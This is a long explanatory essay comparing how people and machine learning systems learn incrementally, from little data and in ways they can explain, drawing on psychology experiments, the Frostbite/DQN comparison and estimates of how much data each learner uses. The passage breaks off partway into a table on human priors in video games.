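# Matching human learning: how people and machines learn step by step, from little data, and in a form they can explain

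## The three properties and how machines learn today

People often learn a new idea from a few examples, keep what they knew before, and can then explain the idea to someone else. Machine learning, in which programs improve from data instead of following hand-written rules, has produced systems that do each of these things in some settings, but few that do all three with the same piece of knowledge.

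A person learning an unfamiliar card game shows all three properties together. The other players explain the basics, and the newcomer plays passably by the fourth round, after losing two or three. They can still play whist, and knowing it probably helped them learn the new game. They can also teach the game to the next guest: follow suit if you can, save your trumps, and get rid of the queen of spades early.

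Learning of this kind is incremental, meaning that the player learns new things one after another while keeping and building on what came before. Machine learning papers mostly call this continual learning. The learning is also data-efficient, or sample-efficient, because the player needs little data or experience to reach a given level of performance. The resulting knowledge is articulable if its holder can state it in words, symbols or code well enough for another learner to use it. The test of an articulable rule is therefore how well the guest plays after hearing it explained, however clumsy or fluent the explanation.

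Incremental learning can fail when a system cannot update what it knows, or when it later loses something it had learned. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people, classifies the first as a failure of learning and the second as a failure of memory.

Each property can occur without the others. A cyclist on a borrowed bicycle learns within minutes how hard to squeeze its brakes, but could not tell anyone how hard that is. Burnell and colleagues note that in people, learning skills can be separate from learning facts. Any reader can learn from a printed rulebook, but the rulebook never changes. Some systems keep learning but need enormous amounts of data. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel describes one such system, Cursor Tab, a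 model that suggests edits to programmers. It keeps learning while people use it, but from more than 400 million requests a day, all of which train it on the same narrow question of which edits users accept.

Some researchers think that the properties support one another in people. Langley, in *The Computational Gauntlet of Human-Like Learning* (2022), lists six features of human learning. People acquire separate mental structures, combine them when they act, add them one at a time, process one experience at a time, use existing knowledge to interpret new experience, and need only a few cases to learn each structure. Langley thinks people learn from so few cases because they learn piecemeal, incrementally and with guidance from what they already know. The list leaves out the ability to say what one has learned, which most machine learning research has also treated as a separate subject.

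### How a neural network learns

Most leading AI systems are neural networks. A network has layers of simple processing units, called neurons, and each connection between neurons has a strength, a number called a weight. An input such as a sentence enters the first layer as numbers, each layer transforms the numbers and passes them on, and the last layer produces an output. The weights determine the output and hold the network's lasting knowledge.

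Training begins with weights that are close to random. For each example, the training program compares the network's output with the desired one and computes a loss, a single number that is larger when the output is worse. For a model that predicts the next word, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 a loss of about 0.7. The program then works out the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

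new weight = old weight − (learning rate × gradient)

A network with a single weight shows the arithmetic. Suppose it multiplies its input by the weight, the weight is 1, the input is 2 and the correct answer is 6. The output is 2, the squared error is 16, and the gradient of that error with respect to the weight is −16. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight moves from 1 to 1.16, so the next output is 2.32 and the error falls to about 13.5. The correct weight is 3, and getting close to it takes many more steps.

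A larger step would fit the example sooner in this toy case. In a real network it would usually do damage, because the network uses the same weights for every input, and a change big enough to fit one example perfectly can spoil the answers to thousands of others. Training in small steps avoids this but requires a great many varied examples. Shared weights also cause catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of an earlier skill when a network trains on something new.

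Developers train language models in stages. In the first, pretraining, a model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Fine-tuning then trains the model further on new data, changing its weights again. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples, such as a large collection of X-ray images with the correct readings. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes those that earn a reward more likely. The reward may come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Patel says in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while a common reinforcement learning method has the model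 attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

Developers normally freeze a model's weights when they put it into service. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from early 2026, points out that a user telling the model it did a good job has no effect on the weights. Developers do release updates, but they prepare them separately and in batches.

### Learning in the weights and learning in the context

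A frozen model can still learn from its context, which is the text or other input available to it while it answers. If a user pastes in the rules of a new card game and a record of three rounds, a good model can play the fourth. Researchers use the term in-context learning for picking up a task from examples or experience in the context, with no change to the weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020. The model computes a set of intermediate values for every word in the context and uses them to produce each new word. The record of the three rounds therefore affects its play while the record remains in the context, but the values are lost when the session ends.

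Patel compares storage in the weights and in the context for Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights. Its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and dividing the total size of the weights by that number gives 0.075 bits per token. The context takes 320 kilobytes per token, about 35 million times as much. These figures are averages of storage space and do not measure what the model can recall, but they suggest why a context can hold a few documents in fine detail and why it cannot keep growing over years of work.

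Companies extend the context with software. A chatbot that seems to remember its user usually has notes stored in a separate database. The harness, the program that feeds the model inputs and controls what it can keep, later puts the relevant notes back into the context. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) treated long contexts as a way to compensate for missing long-term memory. It gave GPT-5 an overall score of 57% on its scale of human-level abilities, while the models of that time scored near 0% on storing new long-term memories. Newer models have since replaced them, but in August 2026 Patel was still describing systems that write files for themselves from one session to the next.

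Two controlled comparisons show that neither in-context learning nor fine-tuning is better in every case. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and co-authors, 2025) gave pretrained models the same information either in the context or through fine-tuning, and tested whether they could use it in new ways. In-context learning generalised more flexibly overall, although fine-tuned models could sometimes reverse a relation they had learned (from "A is B's parent" to "B is A's child", say) when it was part of a larger body of connected knowledge. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used artificial languages with exactly specified grammars, and found that fine-tuning did better when the test strings came from the same language as the training strings. Results for in-context learning also varied a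 good deal between models, while fine-tuned models reached similar levels. The findings are compatible, since fine-tuning may be better for absorbing a regular pattern from many samples, and in-context learning for combining a handful of facts.

The table gives the usual expectation for each route. Its entries are tendencies, and the last column names what evidence would have to settle.

| Property | Learning in the weights | Learning in the context | Open question |
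|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | Lessons last, but new training can damage old skills | Lessons build up within a session and then vanish, unless software saves them | Can new lessons last without harm to earlier ones? |
| Data-efficient | Tends to lack it | Tends to have it | How much of the efficiency did pretraining pay for? |
| Articulable | Tends to lack it: the knowledge is a mass of numbers | Has it in part: people can read the context, but not what the model inferred from it | Does a model's stated rule match the rule that drives its behaviour? |

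### The Frostbite comparison

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known modern statement of the problem, and it is older than today's language models. It sets machines two challenges. The first is to learn new handwritten characters, which people can recognise and redraw after seeing one example. The second is to learn the 1983 Atari video game Frostbite, in which the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo piece by piece before time runs out, while avoiding birds and bears.

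The machine in the comparison was DeepMind's Deep Q-Network, or DQN, which learned from pixels and the score to estimate how much future reward each action would bring. It matched or beat human-level play on 29 of 49 Atari games, but not on Frostbite, which requires planning several moves ahead. A professional gamer practiced each game for about two hours, while the DQN trained on 200 million frames per game, equal to about 924 hours of play, or almost 500 times as much. Training also replayed each frame about eight more times on average. After this training, the DQN scored less than 10% of the professional's score in a controlled test on Frostbite.

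Improved versions soon reached 83% and 96%, so the lasting difference from people was how slowly they learned. The version that ended at 83% scored below 3.5% after two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play, then 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and beat the professional's average of 4,335 points within 15 to 20 minutes, with best scores of 7,810 and 6,710. This was an informal trial on two people with good reason to want to do well, and it compares single sessions with an average over 30. Even a large correction for these weaknesses would leave a gap of hundreds of hours.

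Lake and colleagues attribute the gap to what each learner acquires. The DQN learned a mapping from screens to actions. People, in their account, build a model of how the game works: floes change colour when you land on them, each change adds a block to the igloo, and birds are bad. They can use it for other goals too. A person who knows Frostbite can try for the lowest possible score, catch as many fish as possible, or teach a friend to play, with little or no further practice, whereas the DQN would have needed retraining. If so, quick learning and the ability to explain both come from the model. Lake and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, and add that routine practice turns human skills into less flexible habits.

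Another possible explanation is that learning is divided among several specialised mechanisms. *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning* (2025) compared simulated students in online tutoring environments and found that those with this division needed about as much data as people do. The division mattered more than whether the simulated students used symbolic rules.

The people had played games before and had seen birds and ice, while the DQN started from nothing, so the comparison was arguably unfair. Lake and colleagues agree, and answer that this head start is what needs explaining. A learner's prior, meaning what it assumes before it sees the data, may be innate, built in or learned earlier, and people always start with one. Lake and colleagues doubted that more data and computing power alone would give neural networks an equivalent. Scaling up both in pretraining has since given language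 models a very broad prior, though from far more text than anyone could read. Game-playing agents have improved too. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, one called EfficientZero would probably beat a human novice at an Atari game new to both after two hours of play each, because it plays dozens of simulated games for every real step. The Frostbite figures therefore describe older networks, which learned each game from scratch.

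### Why anyone wants the combination

Cost is the plainest reason. Patel estimates on the Dwarkesh Podcast that teaching a model each new skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write sample answers and marking schemes. Developers can fine-tune an existing model without repeating pretraining, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so Transformer overstates the problem when it likens updating a current model to making a driver repeat all of driving school to learn to park. The best reply to the complaint about cost, also from Patel, is that a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so a very wasteful learner can still be profitable.

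The reply works for common tasks. It works less well where experience is scarce and nobody can replay it a thousand times, as in running a business, arguing a court case, managing an election campaign or learning how a particular firm works as a new employee. Most of this experience now goes unused, but a system that learned efficiently on the job could improve from it. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks this worry is misplaced and expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. If a context could hold six months of work and the model used all of it well, the practical difference would be small for that one job, but the next copy of the model would start without those lessons.

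Knowledge that can be explained has a different kind of value, because other people can inspect, correct and teach it. This matters more if systems keep learning after release. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, warned that earlier safety tests might then no longer be valid. Patel suggests in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that monthly or quarterly inspections would make more sense than a single check before release. These inspections would be easier if inspectors could read what a system had learned since the last one instead of testing everything again, provided that the written account was accurate.

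People can put only part of what they learn into words, though. Patel imagines a line of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each tries it once, writes notes for the next, and leaves. However long the line, no set of notes would let the last student play well on the first try. Any fair standard for machines has to take this human limit into account.

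## The standard to match: what people learn quickly and can put into words

Psychologists use category learning experiments to study the limit on what people can put into words. In each trial, a participant sees an object on a screen, presses a key to assign it to category A or category B, and learns whether the answer was right. An experiment often runs for hundreds of trials. The participant isn't told the rule, but the experimenter knows it and can check how quickly people learn it and whether they can state it afterwards.

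### Rules that people can and cannot state

Suppose the objects are lines of different lengths and tilts. In one version of the experiment, long lines belong to A and short lines to B, and tilt makes no difference. People soon notice this and can say so. In another version, both features matter. If length and tilt are each scored from 0 to 10, a line might belong to A whenever its length score is higher than its tilt score. A line of length 6 would belong to A if its tilt is 4, and to B if its tilt is 8. On a graph of length against tilt, the boundary between the categories is a diagonal. With enough practice people sort these lines well, but they usually cannot explain how, because length and tilt have no common unit in ordinary speech and "longer than it is tilted" means nothing to a listener.

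Ashby and Valentin (2017), in *Multiple Systems of Perceptual Category Learning*, call categories like the length one rule-based and categories like the diagonal one information-integration. A rule-based category can use more than one feature. For "A if the line is long and steep", the learner can decide about length and tilt separately, then join the two decisions with "and". With the diagonal rule, the learner has to combine the features before deciding anything. Reading X-rays for tumours is a real task of this kind. It takes years of training, and expert radiologists can only partly describe what they look for.

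The diagonal version is the length version rotated by 45 degrees. The two categories are equally far apart in both, and a standard statistical program for finding clusters would do equally well on either. Adults still learn the one-feature rule much faster. Pigeons learn both versions at the same rate, which suggests that the diagonal rule is not harder in itself. Macaques and capuchin monkeys, which have no language, also learn the one-feature rule faster. Ashby and Valentin speculate that the advantage people and monkeys share comes from selective attention, the ability to concentrate on one feature and ignore the rest. Finding a simple rule quickly and being able to say it are therefore different abilities, and a machine could have one without the other, as monkeys apparently do.

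### One learning system or two

*A Neuropsychological Theory of Multiple Systems in Category Learning* (Ashby, Alfonso-Reese and colleagues, 1998) explained the difference by proposing that people have two competing learning systems, one verbal and one implicit. The verbal system tests explicit rules, such as "long lines are A". It holds one rule in working memory (the small amount of information people can keep in mind at once) and checks it against each answer. After errors, it drops that rule and switches attention to another. The implicit system gradually attaches responses to what the person sees, more like the way people learn a physical skill, and it depends on frequent and prompt feedback. Both systems learn at the same time, but the verbal system holds the implicit one back while a simple rule is working.

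If this is right, keeping someone's working memory busy should interfere with learning the easy rules more than the hard ones. Ashby's laboratory tested the prediction in 2001 with 130 students, who sorted pictures that varied in background colour and in the colour, shape and number of symbols. The easy rules depended on one feature, and the hard ones on the majority of three. Some students also had to remember a pair of digits on every trial, noting which was greater in value and which was printed larger. This second task raised the number of trials people needed to learn the one-feature rules by 350%, but had no significant effect on the majority rules. If people learned both kinds of rule with a single general-purpose system, the digits should have slowed learning of the hard rules at least as much. The difference was clear for the first two rules people learned in the session but had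 faded by the next two, perhaps because they had got used to the digits.

All the students could describe the one-feature rules by the end of training. None could describe a majority rule, although they had learned to sort by it. Yet the rule is short: choose A if the picture has at least two of these three features. In Allen and Brooks's *Specializing the Operation of an Explicit Rule* (1991), people who were told a rule of this form in advance tended to follow it even when a new object looked more like members of the other category. So a person's inability to state a rule can depend as much on how they learned it as on the rule itself. Someone who can't report the rule after practice might still be able to use it if told it.

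In a similar experiment, reported in *Dual-task interference in perceptual category learning*, Zeithamova and Maddox also found that a working memory task disrupted learning of one-feature rules more than learning of information-integration categories. Scores on the one-feature rules fell into two clusters, as if people had either found the rule or missed it. Scores on the information-integration categories spread around a single average, which is more like what gradual learning would produce.

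Ashby and Valentin list many other differences. Delaying feedback by 2.5 seconds slows learning of information-integration categories, but even a 10-second delay doesn't affect rule learning. People can learn some one-feature rules without feedback. Swapping the response buttons after training hurts performance on information-integration categories but not on rule-based ones. Rules also transfer more easily to new uses. People with more working memory learn rules faster but learn information-integration categories more slowly, possibly because they keep looking for a rule they could state when there isn't one.

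Critics have replied that a single system could produce these results. Nosofsky and Kruschke (2002) argued that an existing model, which classifies each object by its similarity to remembered examples, could account for the digit experiment. Ashby and Ell answered that the versions of the model that fitted the accuracy scores made wrong predictions about other features of the experiment. Newell, Dunn and Kalish (2010), in *The dimensionality of perceptual category learning*, then ran three modified replications of Zeithamova and Maddox's study and found evidence that both kinds of learning rely on a single resource.

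Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, made the more general objection that accuracy is an uneven scale. A distraction that lowers accuracy by 15 points on one task and 3 on another may have damaged learning equally in both, because near 100% a large loss of learning lowers accuracy by only a few points. Their method assumes only that better learning never lowers accuracy on either task. If one underlying quantity drives both tasks, a condition that raises accuracy on one cannot lower it on the other. Suppose one group scores 70% on the rule task and 60% on the diagonal task. One quantity could explain a second group that scores 80% and 62%, despite the unequal gains, but not one that scores 80% and 50%. Stephens and colleagues applied this test to 63 datasets from the papers that Ashby and Valentin had cited, and only 10 gave significant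 evidence of more than one underlying quantity.

Ashby (2019), in *State-trace analysis misinterpreted and misapplied*, replied that passing the test proves nothing, since a model with any number of parts can produce data that one quantity would also explain. The method can count the quantities that vary in an experiment, but not the systems. Ashby also compared the 63 studies to 63 coin tosses that all come up heads, where no single toss proves that the coin is biased but the whole run does. This comparison works only if the studies are independent. Many came from Ashby's own laboratory, and if they share a mistake about what accuracy measures, more studies will not correct it. Ashby's better argument is that the two-system theory predicted many of the results in advance, including the effect of delayed feedback, while the similarity model made no prediction about them. Stephens and colleagues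 did not produce a one-system model that fits all the results. They also acknowledged that some of the experiments may have been too small to pass a stricter test.

The standard for machines does not depend on resolving this dispute, because both sides accept that people learn some categories quickly, as rules they can report, and others by practice.

The difference also fades with experience. Ashby and Valentin describe a series of studies in which people practised one kind of category or the other for almost 14,000 trials over 23 sessions. By the end, a second task no longer disrupted either group, and swapping the buttons disrupted both. In brain areas where activity had tracked rule learning early on, it no longer did. Someone with this much practice may still recite the rule but may no longer use it to answer.

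### How well a concept survives being taught in words

Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019), in *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, measured how well people can use a rule that someone else has explained to them. They recruited 224 people online and paired each teacher with a student. The teacher saw 50 invented creatures and clicked on each to find out whether it belonged to a species with a made-up name. The rules defining the species ranged in difficulty from a single feature to combinations using "and" and "or", such as flowers with purple petals or thorns. The teacher then explained the species to the student freely in an online chat. Both sorted 50 new creatures separately, without access to the chat, and each received a bonus based on their combined score.

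The students, who had never seen a labelled example, were on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers. The conversations took 57 seconds less than the teachers had spent studying. This time difference is less certain, because the teachers had to click on all 50 creatures even if they had already worked out the rule.

Through the chat, students also learned their teacher's own version of the concept, including its errors. Students and their teachers gave different answers for an average of 11.1 of the 50 test creatures. The average rose to 13.5 when Chopra and colleagues compared students with other teachers who had studied the same species.

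Teachers mostly made general statements, such as "they have saber teeth" or that all members of the species had long whiskers, and seldom described individual creatures. Where students did much worse than their teachers, a few teachers had usually failed to use the obvious word. One described wingless bugs as being like a worm with a straightened body. Students could also ask questions, and the follow-up messages outnumbered the teachers' unprompted explanations by 1,751 to 1,012. The result therefore applies to conversation, and it would be unfair to expect the same from a single written note.

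The material was also favourable, since every species followed a logical rule over features that English already has names for. Nobody had to explain a diagonal boundary. For concepts like these, 5.3 points is a good measure of how little people lose when they teach in words.

People make more mistakes on a harder task. In *Learning a Doubly-Exponential Number of Concepts From Few Examples*, Sucholutsky, Zhao and colleagues showed people four drawings of aliens and eight words of an alien language. For each word, a "local expert" pointed out the aliens it applied to, and the participant wrote down what it seemed to mean. In theory, four examples are just enough to tell eight words apart. A word can apply or not apply to each of four aliens, which gives 16 patterns, but a learner who doesn't know which group is the "yes" group cannot tell a pattern from its opposite. That leaves eight distinguishable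 features, and eight yes-or-no features can combine in 256 ways.

People wrote correct definitions for 65% of the words. When they later described new aliens with their notes in view, they got all eight words right 40% of the time, compared with 20% for a control group that saw the same four labelled aliens but skipped the word-by-word stage. These scores are far above chance, even though people learned from only four pictures. People who had understood the words better also did better on the new aliens.

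One of the words applied to all four aliens, so the examples alone could not show what it meant. Nearly half of the participants, 23 of 48, worked it out anyway. Sucholutsky and colleagues think these participants may have reasoned that the teacher presumably considered the word worth teaching, and that it probably described something similar to what the other seven words described.

Children reason about teachers in the same way. *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn* (Gweon, Fan and Kim, 2023) describes experiments in which a knowledgeable adult demonstrates one function of a complicated toy. Children conclude that the toy has no other functions, since a helpful teacher would have shown them, and they explore it less than if the adult had seemed unfamiliar with it. When children teach, they also consider what the learner already knows. If 3 of a toy's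 20 buttons play music, children press all 20 for someone who knows nothing about the toy, but only the 3 for someone who already knows that most buttons do nothing. According to the Princeton researcher Sumers, younger children tend to teach by showing, while older children and adults tend to teach by telling.

A well-chosen example can therefore teach more than a random one, as long as the learner knows that somebody chose it. The same inference misleads children when the teacher has left something out. The number of examples people need also depends on who picked them, which complicates any claim about how few are enough.

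### When people explain themselves wrongly

Chopra's teachers knew that they were looking for a rule and would have to explain it. People are much less reliable when they explain why they did something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the best-known review of the evidence, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking passers-by to compare four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People strongly favoured the pair on the far right, and explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned position, and when asked whether it could have mattered, almost everyone said no.

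Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own behaviour often matched the guesses of outsiders who had only heard the situation described. They concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices and instead supply a plausible cause from general knowledge. Such explanations can be correct, and often are when the real cause is obvious, but correct and incorrect ones feel the same to the speaker.

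The stocking and alien-creature examples are compatible. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), argued that people can accurately report information they are attending to at the time, but become unreliable when they have to reconstruct causes afterwards. A teacher testing the idea that the species has no wings is attending to that idea, while a shopper choosing stockings has no such idea in mind to report. Both speak with confidence, so a listener needs a further experiment, such as moving the stockings around, to tell a faithful statement (one that matches the rule actually driving the behaviour) from a plausible guess.

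Physical skills raise a different problem, because even a true description of a skill may not help anyone learn it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi discussed cycling in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). Cyclists stay upright by steering towards the side on which they are falling, and for a given lean, the sharpness of the curve they need is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off. A physicist's description can therefore be accurate and still fail the test of articulability. Instructions such as "look ahead" help, but as with the saxophone, they cannot replace practice.

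### Revising one belief at a time

People also learn incrementally, in a way that has its own drawbacks. Someone might try to work out how five parts of a machine affect one another by switching them on and off. Even if no part can affect itself through a loop, there are 29,281 possible diagrams of which part affects which, far too many to compare after each observation. In *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*, Bramley and colleagues (2017) proposed that people keep a single diagram in mind and revise a small part of it at a time. The title comes from the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared the growth of knowledge to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, replacing one plank while standing on the others.

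In their model, the learner takes one pair of parts and temporarily assumes that the rest of the diagram is correct. That leaves three options: the first part affects the second, the second affects the first, or neither directly affects the other. The learner chooses among them based on recent evidence, with some randomness, and moves on to another pair. Five parts make ten pairs, so a complete round involves considering 30 options instead of all 29,281 possible diagrams. Three experiments, in which people investigated small causal systems by intervening on them, supported this account.

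Saving effort this way makes people slow to abandon a theory, because each new diagram resembles the last one even when the evidence as a whole favours a very different one. A learner who changes one link at a time may also keep two mistakes if fixing either one alone makes the diagram fit the evidence worse. And since the learner mainly carries forward the current diagram, early observations that it failed to capture may have no further influence.

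People build on earlier ideas as well as repairing them. Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, proposed that a learner who has worked out a useful idea stores it as a unit, which can then become one part of a more complicated idea. They tested this on 570 people over four experiments. In one task, an object marked with stripes and spots changed the length of a bar made of segments:

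new length = old length × number of stripes − number of spots

With two stripes and one spot, a bar of three segments becomes a bar of five (3 × 2 − 1). Some people saw cases that isolated the multiplication before cases that needed the whole rule, and others saw the complicated cases first. People who began with the simple cases were more likely to discover the whole rule, because they already knew what the stripes did and only had to explain the spots. Those who began with the complicated cases tended to settle on a different rule and then had trouble abandoning it, even though both groups eventually saw the same evidence.

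The order of lessons therefore affects both what people learn and how fast they learn it. An ideal reasoner who weighed all the evidence together would reach the same conclusion in any order. ("Inferring a rule from a few examples" describes mathematical models of such a reasoner.) Teachers can arrange lessons in a helpful order, but someone who learns from events as they happen can't choose their order.

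### Whether a machine would need these traits

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) argues that traits like these are responses to three limits. People have limited time to learn, less than a million hours in a lifetime, so they need strong assumptions that let them learn from few examples. Their computation is limited to one brain each, so they break problems into parts and reuse partial solutions. Their communication is limited because they can't copy the contents of one brain into another, so they need language, teaching and institutions to pass on what they know.

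The Rubik's cube is a good example of the second limit. Computers have found the shortest solution from every starting position, and none takes more than 20 moves, but these solutions fill a huge lookup table with little structure for a person to learn. The fastest human methods take about 50 moves, but a short booklet can explain them. They rely on a few dozen to a few hundred memorised sequences and on intermediate goals such as finishing one side.

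Griffiths also suggests how communication could make up for each person holding only one hypothesis. If the next generation prefers to learn from people whose hypotheses best explain what has happened, then over time the popular hypotheses will be roughly those that the evidence supports. The group as a whole then approximates a reasoner who weighs many hypotheses at once, and one person's reluctance to change their mind matters less. This works only if people can pass on their hypotheses fairly accurately, as Chopra's pairs did. Learners must also be able to recognise success, since the pairs passed on mistakes just as readily.

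The argument explains why the traits are useful better than it explains where they came from. Griffiths points out that all vertebrates face the same three limits. A gazelle, for example, has a short life and one brain, and cannot copy its memories to its young. The limits may create a need for language and teaching, but something else must explain why people met that need and gazelles did not.

A machine without people's limits would not necessarily need their traits. Where data is plentiful, a developer can often make up for weak assumptions by collecting more of it. With enough computing power, a program can plan to its final goal without forming subgoals, which may be why experts have found some of the moves of Go programs alien. A developer can also copy a trained network exactly, so the copies do not need to teach one another. On Griffiths's account, such systems are intelligent in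 a different way, and only a machine facing all three limits would be likely to resemble people closely. Griffiths's example is a space probe, which has to learn from what it encounters, with little power and a slow link to Earth.

Many ordinary jobs still impose some of these limits on machines, because they offer little experience to learn from. Copying also solves only part of the communication problem. It duplicates one network, but it does not by itself combine what two separately trained networks have learned, and it does not help a person understand or correct what the network has learned. People need words because they cannot copy brains, but machines also need them to share what they have learned with people, or with other machines that cannot use their weights.

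### A specification

The table sets out how much people can articulate. The figures come from particular experiments and would change with the difficulty of the material.

| What people learn | Can they state it? | Conditions | How completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A logical rule over features with familiar names | Usually | The learner is looking for a rule, and the listener can ask questions | In Chopra and colleagues, students scored 5.3 points below their teachers and shared many of their mistakes |
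| Several new words from four examples | Often | A teacher contrasts the examples, and the learner takes notes | In Sucholutsky and colleagues, 65% of the written meanings were right |
| A category that combines features with no common unit | Rarely | Long practice with prompt feedback | Even expert radiologists give partial descriptions |
| A physical skill | Only in part | Practice, with or without coaching | Words can speed up practice but cannot replace it |
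| The cause of one's own choice | Confidently, but often wrongly | More accurate when the cause is obvious or the person was attending to it | Unknown without a separate test |

People are good at learning and explaining rules based on familiar features. To match them, a machine should learn such a rule from a few dozen examples and explain it well enough that a second learner, given only the explanation and a chance to ask questions, can sort new cases almost as accurately as the machine. The second learner's mistakes deserve as much attention as its score. If the machine misunderstood the rule but the second learner sorts everything correctly, the explanation did not describe what the machine was doing.

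For categories learned by long practice, a machine must perform well to match people, but it needs little ability to explain how. A machine that sorted the diagonal lines accurately but could not explain how would have matched most human participants. One that gave a fluent but false explanation would have matched the people in the stockings study, but that is a poor reason to accept the explanation.

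People's learning also depends on the order of the examples, and some of their errors are hard to correct. A fair test should give the human and machine learners the same examples in the same order, then repeat the comparison with other orders, because a single order could happen to favour one of them. "Teaching people and models the same material" covers how the two compare, but any such comparison first has to establish how much each learner knew beforehand.

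## Counting how much data each learner has used

Measuring data efficiency means counting the data each learner used to reach the same level of performance. For people and language models, the result can change by a factor of a thousand or more, depending on what counts as data, when the count begins and what performance both must reach.

### The raw count

In a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel compares people and models by how many words they learn from. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. (A token is slightly shorter than a word on average, but the difference hardly matters at this scale.) A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has used about 50,000 times as much language as the person, and one trained on 200 trillion has used about a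 million times as much.

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that the adults around a child produce at most about a million words a month, and about 100,000 in homes with little talk. By age 20 this comes to between 30 million and 200 million words, and heavy reading could raise the upper figure to 400 million. Frank compared this with models trained on 500 billion to a trillion tokens and found a gap of a thousandfold to a hundred-thousandfold. Training sets have since grown. According to Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years, which is about a trillion words at Frank's highest rate for speech.

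But the two learners don't end up with the same abilities. A large model has absorbed law, medicine and dozens of languages, and it predicts the next word of a text better than people do. Some of the extra data went into those abilities. Frank also points out that researchers give children simple tasks with plenty of help, and give models complex ones. Still, even a child who hears little speech at home can learn a new board game at school, and language models trained on as few words as that child has heard could not do anything similar.

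Patel concludes that people learn in a fundamentally more efficient way than machines. An online essay from 2026 argues instead that most of the gap disappears when both learners start with comparable knowledge, and that known methods could close most of the rest by using more computing power. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, agrees that some popular comparisons are unfair but still thinks the brain has a much better way of learning. This disagreement affects estimates of the hardware needed to train a human-level AI. Byrnes has guessed that something like one gaming graphics card could be enough, while the online essay estimates at least a thousand times as much.

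### Sight, sound and touch

Children also learn from what they see, and the online essay estimates how much visual data they receive. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each fibre carries about 10 bits a second. With a small allowance for the second eye, which mostly sees the same scene, a child receives about 12 million bits a second. A 12-year-old has been awake for roughly 200 million seconds, so the total is 2.4 × 10^15 bits. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens of text, at about 4 bits of information per token, has received 1.6 × 10^14 bits, or a fifteenth as much.

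Patel estimates that people take in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens through all their senses by adulthood. The essay's figure for sight alone would be 600 trillion tokens at 4 bits per token, at least a thousand times as many. Neither estimate is reliable, because successive glimpses of the same kitchen contain little new information and researchers have no agreed way to discount the repetition.

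Blind people provide a better test. Byrnes estimates that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, yet people born blind are just as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that need sight. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. If the volume of sensory data explained human efficiency, losing most of it should do much more harm.

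This argument rules out the volume of sensory data as the explanation for children's efficiency, but not the senses themselves. A blind child still handles objects, moves around, talks to people and chooses what to explore, and a small amount of such experience may teach as much as a great deal of text. Frank and the Lancaster researchers both list social interaction and experience through several senses among the likely reasons children learn so efficiently.

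### What evolution could have supplied

Another objection to the raw count is that it leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. Some researchers think of this as the human equivalent of pretraining.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to contain a trained network of the brain's size. Patel puts it at about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. The genome actually holds at most about 750 megabytes, because each of its 3 billion letters is one of four and needs only two bits. Most of the brain's connections must therefore get their strengths from growth and experience during a person's life.

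A small genome could still contain much of what makes learning efficient. Patel suggests that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions for the brain to reduce. Some developmental psychologists think that babies are born with basic expectations about objects and other people. A few well-chosen assumptions of this kind take little space to store and can save a learner from considering vast numbers of useless possibilities. Evolution may therefore explain much of the gap without having stored anything like trillions of words, though a developer would still have to find out what those assumptions are.

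### Hiding what people already know

By adulthood, people have added years of experience to whatever they were born with. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this knowledge helps by altering a game so that players could no longer rely on it. They built the original game with platforms, ladders, spikes, a monster, a key and a door. Nobody told players that they had to fetch the key and reach the door. The researchers changed the appearance or controls while keeping the underlying game the same, and gave each version to 120 new players.

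| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
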